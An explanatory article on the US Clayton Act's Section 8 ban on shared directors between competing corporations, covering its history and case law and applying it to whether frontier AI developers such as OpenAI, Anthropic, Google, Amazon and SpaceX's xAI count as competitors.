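# The US ban on shared directors between competitors, and the boards of frontier AI developers

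## What does Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbid?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Lawyers call such a link an interlock, or an interlocking directorate. The ban covers most of the economy, and it now affects frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One person generally may not sit on the boards of two companies that build rival models. If both companies are corporations above a modest size, and they sell competing products in more than small amounts, the second seat is illegal even if the person holding it has done nothing else wrong. Most disputes are about whether these conditions are met.

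A board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and sees the company's confidential plans. Someone who sits on the boards of two competitors can influence both businesses, and holding both positions is itself the offence. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the ban, and private parties can also sue. The usual outcome is that the director resigns.

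### The elements of the ban

The main provision of Section 8, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, forbids a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if both are large enough. The meaning of several of these terms is not obvious.

"Person" ordinarily means a human being, but the Clayton Act's definition also includes corporations and associations, as Holian, Rocco and colleagues (2023) point out in *21st Century Section 8 Enforcement*. An investment firm may therefore violate Section 8 itself if it sends different employees to the boards of competitors. A company can also violate Section 8 by sharing a director with a competitor. The FTC ordered both the manufacturer TRW and its shared director, Horace Shepard, to stop violating Section 8. Both challenged the order, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding of a violation against each of them in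 *TRW, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1981).

Section 8 applies only when a person holds both positions at the same time. A director who leaves one company on Friday and joins its rival on Monday has not broken it, regardless of what she remembers from the first board. If a seat was lawful when the person took it, but the companies later become competitors or outgrow an exemption, the person has a year before the seat becomes illegal.

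Congress defined "officer" narrowly, as someone the board elects or chooses. A chief executive normally qualifies, but a head of research whom the chief executive hires without a board decision does not, even if that person knows more about the company's upcoming models than any director.

Both companies must be corporations engaged in commerce, and the ban does not apply if either is a bank or trust company. In 1975 the government brought test cases on the bank exclusion against ten corporations and five individuals, each of whom sat on the boards of both an insurance company and a bank or bank holding company. Everyone agreed that the banks and insurers competed for mortgage and real estate loans. The government argued that Congress had meant to exclude only links between one bank and another. In *BankAmerica Corp. et al. v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes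 to three, holding that a bank and an insurer are plainly not both corporations "other than banks". It also gave weight to the fact that no agency had tried to apply the ban to such pairs for sixty years. Justice White, in dissent, found the wording much less plain. He imagined a law against owning two cars "other than Fords" and doubted that anyone could tell from those words alone whether it allowed a person to own a Ford and a Chevrolet. Congress kept the exclusion when it rewrote Section 8 in 1990.

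The two corporations must also be "by virtue of their business and location of operation, competitors", so that an agreement between them to stop competing would violate the antitrust laws. Courts have had to interpret this requirement, which is the hardest element to apply to AI companies.

The last requirement is that each corporation have capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold, which Congress set at $10 million and tied to growth in the gross national product. The FTC publishes the adjusted threshold every January. For 2025 it was $51.4 million, according to *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, *Columbia Law Review*, 2025). That article describes the measure as assets, while Holian and colleagues call it net worth, which is closer to the statutory words. Neither measure depends on sales, so a start-up that has raised a few hundred million dollars can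 exceed the threshold before it has sold anything. Sales do matter for the three de minimis exemptions, which cover companies that earn little from competing products.

### Why Congress acted in 1914

The Sherman Act of 1890 had already outlawed agreements in restraint of trade, but it applied to companies only after they had colluded or monopolised. Businesses looked for ways to coordinate while staying nominally separate. According to Miles and colleagues, courts broke up some of the great monopolies, but small groups of firms replaced them and avoided hard competition partly by putting directors on each other's boards.

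Two congressional investigations documented the practice. The Stanley Committee examined the United States Steel Corporation and reported in 1912. The Pujo Committee examined the concentration of control over money and credit, chiefly among New York investment bankers, and reported in 1913. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who advised President Woodrow Wilson and later became a Supreme Court justice, turned their findings into a polemic, *Other People's Money*. One chapter, published in *Harper's Weekly* in December 1913, follows a single sum of money around what Brandeis called an endless chain. The banker J. P. Morgan, or one of his partners, sits on the board of a railroad and has it sell bonds to Morgan's own firm. The firm borrows the money to buy the bonds from a trust company that has a Morgan director, then sells them to an insurer that also has one. The railroad spends the proceeds on rails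 from U.S. Steel, which has a Morgan director too, and U.S. Steel buys its electrical supplies from General Electric, which has another.

Brandeis admitted that the example was partly invented, but the Stanley Committee's figures were real. It found that the few men who controlled U.S. Steel were also directors of 29 other railroad systems, with 126,000 miles of line, more than half the country's total.

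He argued that a shared director between rivals tends to suppress competition, and that one between companies that do business with each other breeds disloyalty, because "no man can serve two masters". He wanted Congress to forbid both. His deepest objection was political. He thought the bankers' power endangered industrial and political liberty, and he wrote that even conclusive proof that interlocks were efficient and good for every stockholder would not have changed his mind.

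In his 1914 message to Congress, Wilson asked for a law that would "effectively prohibit and prevent such interlockings" among great corporations (quoted in FTC 1951). Congress passed a much weaker law. An early draft would have treated a shared director as conclusive evidence that two companies did not really compete, and so as a violation of the Sherman Act if they were natural competitors. Brandeis testified that even this was inadequate, because it did not cover suppliers and customers. The final Act had separate rules for banks and railroads. For ordinary industrial companies, as the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in 1983, it forbade only shared directors between competing corporations, and no vertical interlocks. Much of what Section 8 does not cover today goes back to that choice.

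### Illegal without proof of harm

Antitrust law usually requires a plaintiff to show that some conduct harmed competition or was likely to. Section 8 is a per se rule, so the conduct it forbids is illegal without such proof. The leading case is *United States v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1953), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. A man named Weinberg was a director of both Sears, the retailer, and B. F. Goodrich, the tyre maker, and the government asked the court to order him off one or both boards. Sears argued that the statute's phrase about eliminating competition "by agreement" referred only to a merger, so the court would have to ask whether a merger of the two companies would be lawful. The judge rejected that reading and wrote that Congress meant to "nip in the bud" antitrust violations that had barely begun, by removing the chance and temptation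 to commit them. The government won without a trial, and Weinberg resigned from Sears that September, as the same court recounted five years later in *United States v. Sears*.

Two federal appeals courts have questioned the per se rule. In 1984 the Tenth Circuit called interlocks technical violations and questioned whether they were illegal per se. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit suggested that courts would forbid an interlock only where they would also forbid a merger. Neither remark is binding, because neither was needed to decide the case. Miles and colleagues reply that the Seventh Circuit's version contradicts the statute's text and overlooks a 1990 bill in Congress that contained the same merger test. The FTC's top competition official supported the test, arguing that interlocks should be illegal only when they tend to lessen competition, but Congress declined to adopt it. That history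 makes the per se reading hard to challenge, and it leaves a company accused of an interlock with little to argue except that it does not compete with the other company or that an exemption applies.

Congress wanted to prevent two problems that can arise when competitors share a director. The first is divided loyalty. A director owes a duty to act in each company's interest, but a price cut or new product that helps one competitor may well hurt the other. The easiest way to avoid that conflict is for both companies to compete a little less. The second problem is the flow of information. In the CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Interlocking* (2023), a collection of articles on Section 8, the legal scholar Florence Thépot notes that directors see a company's strategy, accounts and plans for executive pay. Such knowledge helps rivals reach an understanding and then check that everyone is keeping to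 it. She cites the international uranium and diamond cartels, which networks of shared directors helped hold together. A person on the boards of two AI developers might learn both companies' release dates and planned prices through ordinary board work.

James Halverson, who chaired the American Bar Association's antitrust section, raised a reasonable objection to the ban before the Senate in 1986. He said that directors no longer ran companies as they had in Morgan's day, and that lower-level employees set prices and developed products, so collusion through the boardroom had become unlikely. Boards do not set daily prices, but that is a better argument against limiting the ban to directors than against having a ban at all. Congress reached a similar conclusion when it extended the ban to officers.

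### The 1990 amendment

By the time Halverson spoke, companies' more immediate complaint was that the 1914 wording had no exception for trivial overlaps. Some courts had inferred one, and corporate lawyers relied on it until the Ninth Circuit rejected it in the TRW case. The FTC rejected it two years later, so a single minor product in common could now disqualify a director. Douglas Ginsburg, then head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, pointed out that the rule perversely deprived small firms of good directors, because a candidate forced to choose between two boards would usually pick the larger company.

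After several failed bills, Congress rewrote Section 8 in 1990. Holian and colleagues trace the changes. Congress extended the ban to officers whom the board elects or chooses, but narrowed it by adding the three de minimis exemptions and raising the size threshold from $1 million to $10 million. Each company must now exceed the threshold, whereas previously only one had to. Congress also deleted a phrase that had covered companies that used to compete, so the ban now applies only to current competitors.

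Companies whose interlock is exempt from Section 8 are still subject to the rest of antitrust law. In guidance, the FTC (2017) warned that the Sherman Act still applies to collusion or unreasonable information sharing through an exempt interlock. It added that it might also use Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair methods of competition, against interlocks that fall outside the technical terms of Section 8 but conflict with its policy.

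### Which links count

Weinberg's two seats were an individual interlock, in which the same person serves both companies. In an investor-level interlock, two different people from the same investment firm sit on the boards of two rivals. Suppose a venture capital firm backs two AI developers and puts one partner on each board. Neither partner holds both seats, but they work for the same firm, share in its profits and can easily talk to each other. The DOJ and FTC have long argued that the firm itself is then the "person" serving on both boards, acting through people it controls. Lawyers call this theory deputization, and the law on it is unsettled. This matters because Miles and colleagues found that investor-level interlocks are more common than individual ones among North American companies.

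Section 8 also covers only links between competitors, not vertical relationships between a supplier and its customer. Someone may sit on the boards of both a cloud provider and an AI developer that rents the provider's computers, as long as the two companies do not also compete. But a cloud provider may sell AI models of its own, and then the two companies are competitors as well as supplier and customer. Section 8 makes no exception for competitors that have a supply contract.

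The ban applies only to companies that compete with each other, although people often describe it as covering any two companies in the same industry. Miles and colleagues give the example of one company that makes only sinks and another that makes only toilets. Both belong to the plumbing supplies industry, but no customer chooses between them. Similarly, a pizza parlour in Chicago does not compete with one in Los Angeles. The law professor Yaron Nili counted 2,180 director overlaps within industries among 1,500 large public companies in 2016. Some of those overlaps were surely lawful, because he used official industry codes, which he describes in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle as a crude proxy for competition.

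Firms in different industries can also be competitors. The banks and insurance companies in the 1983 case would ordinarily be placed in different industries, but they competed for the same mortgage borrowers. The label "AI company" is therefore a poor guide to whether two firms compete. A firm that trains a general-purpose chatbot may share a director with a firm that designs AI chips if neither sells what the other sells. But a software company that isn't usually considered an AI developer may compete with the chatbot firm for the same customers.

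## When are two companies competitors under Section 8?

Under Section 8, two companies are competitors if "the elimination of competition by agreement between them" would violate the antitrust laws. A court therefore has to imagine an agreement that ends their competition and decide whether it would be illegal. The answer depends on the kind of agreement, which Congress did not specify.

On the agreement reading, the imagined deal is an ordinary cartel, in which the companies fix prices or divide customers or territories. Such deals are illegal per se, however small the companies are, so the ban covers almost any two real rivals. On the merger reading, the ban applies only if a merger between the companies would violate Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. Many rivals could merge without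 coming close to either effect, so the ban would not cover them.

Suppose fifty coffee roasters sell in a region, each with about 2 per cent of sales. If two of them merged, they would have only 4 per cent, and enforcers would probably not object. If they instead agreed on prices, they would break the Sherman Act, and their small share would be no defence. One person could therefore sit on both boards under the merger reading but not under the agreement reading. The choice of reading matters mainly for rivals in crowded markets, such as two small makers of AI transcription software. It hardly matters in a market with only two or three large sellers, because a merger and a price-fixing deal would both be illegal.

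### United States v. Sears, Roebuck

No court had interpreted this part of Section 8 before the Sears case of 1953, thirty-nine years after Congress passed it. Sidney Weinberg, who ran the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had sat on the boards of both Sears and Goodrich for many years. Goodrich made tyres and also ran shops, and the two companies admitted that they competed in seven lines of goods: home appliances, hardware, car supplies, sporting goods, tyres, radios and televisions, and toys. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York counted 110 Sears stores and 112 Goodrich stores selling these goods in the same 97 communities. In 1951 those Sears stores sold more than $65 million worth of these goods, and the Goodrich stores sold more than $16 million worth.

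The only remaining dispute was over what the statute meant. Sears's lawyers argued that Weinberg could keep both seats because a merger of the two companies would be lawful. They said the government had not shown that the companies together could substantially restrain trade or create a monopoly. They also had a good point about the wording. If the test is a cartel agreement, the clause after the word "competitors" seems to add nothing, because price-fixing between any two competitors is already illegal.

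Judge Edward Weinfeld replied that the clause kept the ban within Congress's power over interstate commerce. Without it, the ban would have reached two companies that each did some business across state lines but competed with each other only inside one state. He admitted that the clause was "not crystal clear", and his explanation, though clever, is not an obvious reading of it. But he pointed out that the wording didn't clearly support the merger reading either, because Congress could have written "by agreement of merger" and did not.

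Weinfeld's other arguments from the text are stronger. The 1914 wording referred to a violation of "any of the provisions of any of the antitrust laws". Companies commonly broke those laws at the time by fixing prices and dividing territories, so it would be odd to read such broad words as covering only mergers. Weinfeld also thought Congress had deliberately left the phrase about substantially lessening competition out of Section 8, since it had put the phrase into Section 7 and other parts of the Clayton Act but used a size threshold in Section 8 instead.

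He also argued that the merger test was unworkable, because a merger's legality depends partly on the companies' reasons for it, and a court can't discover the purpose of a merger that nobody is planning. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because legality under Section 7 depends on a merger's probable effects, which enforcers now predict routinely. A court could judge a hypothetical merger, though the litigation would be expensive.

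The best historical evidence for the merger reading came from Senator Albert Cummins, who told the Senate in August 1914 that the clause in practice made interlocks unlawful only where a consolidation of the companies would also be unlawful. Weinfeld gave this little weight. Cummins was attacking the provision as "half hearted and feeble" to win votes for his own much stricter amendment, so he had reason to make it sound narrow. The Senate defeated his amendment by 44 votes to 15. Weinfeld drew no inference from the vote, because senators might have objected to other parts of the amendment.

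Finally, Sears's lawyers argued that Weinberg's two seats did not harm the public. The government had not shown that the companies had agreed to restrain competition or were likely to, and it did not contend that the shared director had any such effect. Weinfeld answered that Section 8 is preventive, and he imagined a town of 30,000 people where both companies sell refrigerators. Those sales might be trivial to either company and too small to notice in national figures, but they could meet the town's entire demand. If the companies fixed the price there or one withdrew, the town's buyers would lose the benefit of competition.

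### A contrary sentence from the Seventh Circuit

Nearly sixty years later, Sears was in court again over shared directors. It had merged with Kmart in 2005, and two shareholders sued on the company's behalf over two members of its board. William Crowley was also a director of AutoNation and AutoZone, and Ann Reese was also a director of Jones Apparel. The shareholders considered all three companies competitors of Sears. The two sides proposed a settlement in which one of the directors would resign and the shareholders' lawyers could ask for up to $925,000. Another shareholder, Theodore Frank, thought this was a bad deal and appealed.

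The result was the Seventh Circuit's *Theodore Frank, et al v. Robert F. Booth Trust, et al* (2012), usually cited as *Robert F. Booth Trust v. Crowley*. In a passage about the cost of antitrust suits, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a judge in a Section 8 case "must define a market and decide whether a merger" between the two companies would be unlawful. He cited no authority for this merger reading and did not mention the 1953 decision.

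The shareholders lost for other reasons. Private parties can bring antitrust suits only over the kind of harm that the antitrust laws exist to prevent, and shareholders tend to profit when their company faces less competition. Delaware law also required the shareholders to ask the board to act before they sued. The sentence about mergers was not a holding, because neither reason depended on it. It is also hard to reconcile with *Protectoseal Co. v. Barancik*, a 1973 decision of the same court that Easterbrook cited on a different point. Miles and colleagues note that the earlier judges contrasted the "simple objective criteria" of Section 8 with the inquiry that Section 7 requires. Still, any company defending an interlock in Chicago would quote the sentence, because Easterbrook and Richard Posner, who sat with him, are two of the most influential antitrust scholars of their generation.

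The other main argument against a merger test is that Congress rejected one in 1990. According to a Competition Policy International article, the proposal would have exempted interlocks between companies that could have obtained merger clearance under Section 7. Congress instead chose exemptions based on competitive sales.

The rejected 1990 proposal is better evidence of what Section 8 means than most rejected proposals, which are usually poor evidence of a law's meaning, as Weinfeld said of the Cummins amendment. Congress was rewriting Section 8 at the time, partly because companies complained about trivial overlaps, and it chose a different solution to that complaint. If the Act had already allowed interlocks between companies that could lawfully merge, nobody would have needed to propose an exemption for them.

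Congress also kept the disputed clause almost word for word nearly four decades after the Sears decision, shortening "any of the provisions of any of the antitrust laws" to "any of the antitrust laws". The official U.S. Code notes on the amendment mention no new meaning for "competitors". The agreement reading is therefore a much safer guide to the law, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

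### Rivals with different products

Under the agreement reading, the main issue is whether the two companies compete. Few early cases tested this, because the companies usually admitted that they competed, as Sears and Goodrich had. When the Ninth Circuit decided the TRW case in 1981, it knew of no reported decision that had directly addressed the question. The companies in that case sold different products.

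TRW and Addressograph-Multigraph, an office equipment maker, both sold terminals that let a shop check a customer's credit at the till. TRW's terminal was a small keyboard and display that connected to a central computer through a separate controller, and it sold mainly to department stores and savings institutions. Addressograph's was larger, needed no controller, could read credit cards and print, and sold mostly to small shops. The two companies had no customers in common, and in almost every case only one of them could meet a customer's requirements.

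The FTC found that they were competitors anyway, for four reasons. Their machines did the same general job, they went after the same buyers, each tried to convince those buyers that its product suited them best, and both tried or offered to modify their equipment to fit buyers' needs.

TRW and Addressograph both sought the business of Glendale Federal Savings. In the summer of 1974, Glendale contacted TRW and three other companies about a system for handling its customers' deposits and withdrawals electronically. Addressograph was not among them, but it approached Glendale and demonstrated its terminal in late August. Glendale found the machine inadequate, but Addressograph kept trying to sell it. TRW eventually designed a new terminal for use at supermarket checkouts and signed a contract in March 1975. The court considered the two companies to have competed for Glendale's business even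 though Addressograph never had a suitable machine to offer.

TRW wanted a stricter test, borrowed from merger cases, based on whether customers could reasonably substitute one product for the other and on cross-elasticity of demand. Cross-elasticity measures how much demand for one product changes when the price of another changes. The judges thought this test too narrow, especially for a young industry. When products still vary widely and customers do not yet have standard needs, cross-elasticity may be impossible to measure, but companies can still compete for the same customers. The judges would also consider whether the industry and its customers regard the products as competing, whether companies make them by similar methods, and whether they have distinct groups of buyers.

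This test is broad, but companies whose products do different jobs, such as sinks and toilets, do not compete merely because they try to sell to the same builder. A company that sells a general chatbot and one that sells a model adapted for legal work are closer to TRW and Addressograph, at least if both pitch to the same law firms and promise to adapt their products.

The court was also reviewing an agency's decision, so it asked only whether "substantial evidence" supported the FTC's finding, a standard that requires less than the weight of the evidence. A judge who heard the same facts afresh in a DOJ suit could have reached the opposite conclusion.

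### How much market definition?

Easterbrook's sentence also implied that a judge must define a market in every Section 8 case. Defining a market means identifying the products and places buyers can readily switch between, so that the court can measure market shares and predict the effect of a merger or practice. The TRW court held that Section 8 does not require this. The court looks only at the two companies, and the government does not have to prove any effect on competition. The FTC relies on the decision in its guidance to companies, which distinguishes Section 8's test for competitors from the market definition used in other antitrust cases.

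The difference can decide a case. In the Second Circuit's *Kennecott Copper Corporation v. Curtiss-Wright Corporation* (1978), the copper producer Kennecott tried to keep the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, a minority shareholder, off its board. Companies in both corporate groups sold fabric filter bags, which catch industrial dust. Kennecott claimed under Section 7 that Curtiss-Wright's purchase of its shares threatened competition in those bags, and its witness estimated that five firms controlled 80 per cent of the US market.

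The judges found the estimate almost meaningless because Kennecott had not shown which products were interchangeable. One firm might make bags for the coal industry and another might make quite different bags for cement plants. The judges ordered a new trial on that claim. Under the later TRW approach, proof that the two bag makers regularly pursued the same factories as customers might have been enough to show that they competed, even without a figure for the whole market.

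Enforcers still need evidence that the companies compete, and one convenient source is the "risk factors" section of annual reports, where public companies often name their rivals. Michelle Hale and Jake Philipoom (*CPI Antitrust Chronicle*, Competition Policy International, 2023) report that the DOJ had been investigating possible interlocks on the basis of those lists. They argue that a company on such a list is not necessarily a competitor under Section 8. That must be right, because a company warning investors about risks has reason to name any firm that might threaten its business, including those that don't yet sell anything similar. But the TRW court treated the industry's view of who competes as relevant, so a company that has named a rival to its investors will find it awkward to tell a court that the two do not compete.

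Companies also compete as buyers, most visibly for skilled staff. In the same collection, Nandu Machiraju, Darley Maw and Daniel Gao argue that the 1990 amendment excluded this kind of competition from Section 8. The statute supports this reading. It exempts an interlock if either company's competitive sales fall below a set amount, and it counts only revenue from products and services sold in competition with the other company. Two AI laboratories that try to hire the same researchers but sell nothing in competition have competitive sales of zero, so their competition for staff cannot by itself make a shared director illegal.

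### Companies that may compete later

Section 8 applies to corporations that "are" competitors, which most naturally means current competitors. Miles and colleagues read the present law that way, although they see a plausible argument that Congress meant to include potential competitors. They would like the ban to cover some potential competitors. The TRW court expressly left the question open, for a reason related to the disputed clause.

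The FTC's lawyers in that case argued that the clause about eliminating competition by agreement defined "competitors" rather than adding a separate requirement. This would have made the ban much broader. Suppose one company sells a product and a second is about to launch a rival to it. If the second agreed to stay out in return for a share of the profits, the agreement might well be illegal even though the two had never competed for a sale. Under the lawyers' definition, they could therefore already be competitors under Section 8. The Commission rejected that argument, and nobody revived it on appeal. In the Commission's view, two companies must be competitors in the ordinary sense before it matters whether an agreement between them would be illegal.

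Two companies can be competitors in the ordinary sense before one of them has made a sale. The FTC told the Ninth Circuit that TRW and Addressograph became competitors in May 1973, when Addressograph announced its terminal, although it didn't sell one until October. The judges did not need to settle the exact date, but they accepted that companies can compete by trying to make a sale even when neither succeeds. A company that is offering an unfinished product to its rival's customers is therefore in a different position from one that merely has the skills to enter the market someday. The exemptions have since made this distinction less important, because a company that has only just begun to sell will usually have too little revenue to trigger the ban. The FTC still advises companies with an interlock to keep track of new products that might make them competitors.

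### Parents and subsidiaries

Many large companies do business through subsidiaries, which are legally separate corporations. If two parent companies share a director but only their subsidiaries compete, it is not obvious that the parents are "competitors".

Kennecott raised this question too. Curtiss-Wright owned about two-thirds of Dorr-Oliver, which owned about two-thirds of the common stock of National Filter Media, the bag maker. Kennecott owned Carborundum, which had a division that made Kennecott's bags. The trial judge ruled that Section 8 forbids parents from sharing a director when their subsidiaries compete, so a Curtiss-Wright director could not join Kennecott's board.

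The Second Circuit reversed, finding no support for such a general rule in the statute's language, its history or the few relevant cases. Nobody from Curtiss-Wright or Dorr-Oliver had ever told National how to run its business. The court declined to decide how the statute would apply if a parent closely controlled its subsidiary and dictated its policies.

One of the cases they cited was *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Baldwin-Montrose Chemical Co.*, a 1966 decision of a New York trial court. It contains the much broader statement that parents and subsidiaries "are not to be considered" in deciding whether two interlocked companies compete. Taken literally, this would let any company escape Section 8 by moving its competing business into a subsidiary and keeping the shared director on the parent's board.

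That possibility troubled the judges in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Crocker National Corp* (1981), one of the bank and insurance cases that later went to the Supreme Court. Some of the shared directors sat on the boards of bank holding companies, which did not compete with the insurers in lending but wholly owned banks that did. The judges agreed that a parent is not a competitor merely because its subsidiary is one, but held that the answer depends on how far the parent controls the subsidiary's business. These holding companies elected all of their banks' directors, who managed the banks and chose their officers, so the judges counted the banks' business as the parents' own. As for the *Paramount* statement, the judges observed that some of the affiliated companies in that case were in completely unrelated businesses, that any competition between the subsidiaries was trivial,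 and that the Section 8 claim was moot anyway.

The Supreme Court reversed *Crocker* in 1983 because of the exclusion for banks, not because of the control test. The decision therefore doesn't make the test binding, though other courts can still use its reasoning. The test is also easier to reconcile with *Kennecott* than the opposite results suggest, since the Second Circuit had left open the case of close control that the Ninth Circuit then faced. Miles and colleagues go further and think that courts were wrong to excuse parent companies whose subsidiaries competed.

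Under the control test, a holding company such as Alphabet would be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that only its wholly owned subsidiary Google competes with other AI developers. The test is harder to apply to looser corporate groups. Dorr-Oliver had three of the six seats on National's board and Curtiss-Wright had none, but their combined shareholdings gave them considerable power over National if they had chosen to use it. The Second Circuit considered whether they had actually given National instructions. A court that considered their power to do so might have decided the case differently.

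## Which frontier AI developers compete, and do any share a director?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest rivals among the frontier AI developers, and nobody is a director of both. Other pairs are harder to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in AI developers, rent them computers and resell their models, but they also sell models of their own. Several of the large companies also compete with each other in businesses that have little to do with AI models, and Section 8 covers that competition too.

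### What the companies sell

A developer usually trains a few large models and sells them in several forms. The main products, and the companies that sell them against each other, are:

| Product | What the customer gets | Main sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Model access for programmers | A connection, called an API, through which the customer's own software uses the model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft |
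| Chatbot subscriptions | A general assistant for a monthly fee | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), Microsoft (Copilot) |
| Coding agents | A program that writes, tests and changes software with little supervision | Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex), Microsoft (GitHub Copilot), Google, Amazon |
| Business software with AI inside | An assistant that works with a company's documents, email and data | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |

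The products overlap. According to the research firm Sacra, Claude Code also handles documentation, analysis and file creation, so it competes partly with office software. Customers can also buy one developer's model inside another company's product. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot lets programmers choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Anthropic supplies Microsoft with a model while trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers.

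Some of the companies also compete for advertisers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which brought it into the main business of Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic has never sold an advertisement and earns its money from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* calls it OpenAI's closest competitor. Both companies sell all four products in the table, often to the same organisations. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Any other company selling AI to large American businesses has to approach many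 of the same buyers.

TRW and Addressograph counted as competitors without a single customer in common, and OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer competitors. A lawyer defending a shared director would probably still point to the difference in their customers. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, City AM reports, whereas OpenAI is best known for a chatbot with a huge consumer audience. But if the two companies agreed to leave consumers to OpenAI and businesses to Anthropic, they would be illegally dividing a market.

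There is also some evidence that customers respond when one company's models fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. He puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. He considers this disappointing after the growth of the spring and links it to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful relative to those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the figure is consistent with a market in which customers can switch, but it doesn't establish how many did.

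Investors compare the two companies in the same way. In June 2026 PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic highly for the durability of its position, citing its model's 10.6-point lead over OpenAI's on a coding test. Both companies have since released newer models, so the lead may be gone. The size of the lead matters less for Section 8 than the fact that the people who value these companies treat one's gain as the other's loss.

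Google also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, since it sells its Gemini models in every form that they sell theirs. xAI, the developer of Grok, is a competitor too, although its sales are harder to see. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes a race in which Anthropic leads OpenAI and SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI.

### Partners that are also rivals

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer for years and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. It also sells Copilot to businesses that could buy ChatGPT instead. In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in AI and in search and news advertising. Companies can list too many rivals in such reports, but this entry matches what Microsoft and OpenAI sell.

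Anthropic has a similar relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all three of which Fried describes as its investors, suppliers and competitors. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. According to Rijo, Anthropic has promised to pay the three companies at least $269 billion for computing.

Google and Anthropic are competitors as well as partners. A shared director could help Google set the price at which it rents computers to Anthropic. The same director could also see Anthropic's plans for its next model and then help Google decide how to price Gemini. Section 8 applies because Gemini competes with Claude. It does not cover the conflict over computer rents, which is vertical, meaning between a supplier and its customer.

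SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, competes with Anthropic but also rents computers to it, originally for $1.25 billion a month. That monthly rent was more than SpaceX's AI unit, which includes xAI and the social network X, made in revenue in the whole first quarter of 2026 ($818 million), according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Fried reports that the payments could now reach $3.1 billion a month, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

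SpaceX may well care more about keeping Anthropic as a tenant than about winning customers from it. That would give SpaceX an economic reason to compete less hard, but it would not make the two companies any less competitors in law. Someone who sat on both boards would be in an especially awkward position, with a say in both the rent SpaceX charges and Anthropic's means of paying it.

### Resellers, chipmakers and free models

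Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon and Anthropic therefore overlap in two ways, because Amazon both offers Claude and develops its own models. The law may treat the two overlaps differently.

A company that wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's Bedrock service. Both sellers want that customer, but they offer the same model, and Amazon depends on Anthropic for it. Courts often judge restrictions between a supplier and its reseller by their effects, even when the supplier also sells directly. Amazon could argue that an agreement about who sells Claude to whom would not necessarily be illegal, so this overlap alone would not make the two companies competitors under Section 8.

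That argument does not work for Nova. If Amazon agreed to withdraw Nova in return for a larger commission on Claude, customers would lose a separate product, and the deal would look much more like an agreement between rivals to stop competing. Amazon could still say that few customers seriously choose between the two models. Under the TRW approach, the answer would depend on whether sales records show Amazon's staff pitching Nova to customers that Anthropic is also pursuing.

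Nvidia is mainly a supplier of the chips that most developers use to train and run their models. But it also releases its own models, called Nemotron, and publishes their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can run them without paying Nvidia for each use. Nvidia sells more chips when people use more AI of any kind, so it has less reason than OpenAI to care whose model a customer picks.

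Nvidia's free Nemotron models may compete with OpenAI's products, whatever Nvidia's motive for releasing them. A company that runs Nemotron on its own computers may not need to pay OpenAI for the same job. If OpenAI paid Nvidia to stop releasing models, the deal would be hard to defend. There is therefore a reasonable case that the two are competitors. The argument that the ban would apply is weak, however, because the de minimis exemptions are based on revenue, and a free model directly brings in little or none.

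Meta raises the same problem on a larger scale. It gave away the weights of its Llama models for years and offers its Meta AI assistant free to users of its social networks. A business that adopts Llama may stop buying Claude, yet may never pay Meta anything. Meta's overlap with OpenAI is more conventional, since both now seek advertising revenue. Anthropic sells no advertising, so the case that it competes with Meta is weaker and has to rest on the models and the products built from them.

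### DeepMind and xAI inside their parents

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and Google sells them. DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet wholly owns, so Alphabet's directors are two levels above DeepMind. That separation is unlikely to matter under the Ninth Circuit's control test, because Alphabet and Google have had the same chief executive since 2019, and Alphabet can decide how much DeepMind spends and which products Google builds from DeepMind's work.

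xAI was an independent company until SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a summary of the company's registration statement, sets out the chain: SpaceX owns xAI, and xAI owns X. It also reports that about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features. SpaceX presents xAI and X to investors as one of its own units, and it signed the contract to rent computers to Anthropic. Those facts suggest that it runs the AI business itself and does not merely hold shares in it.

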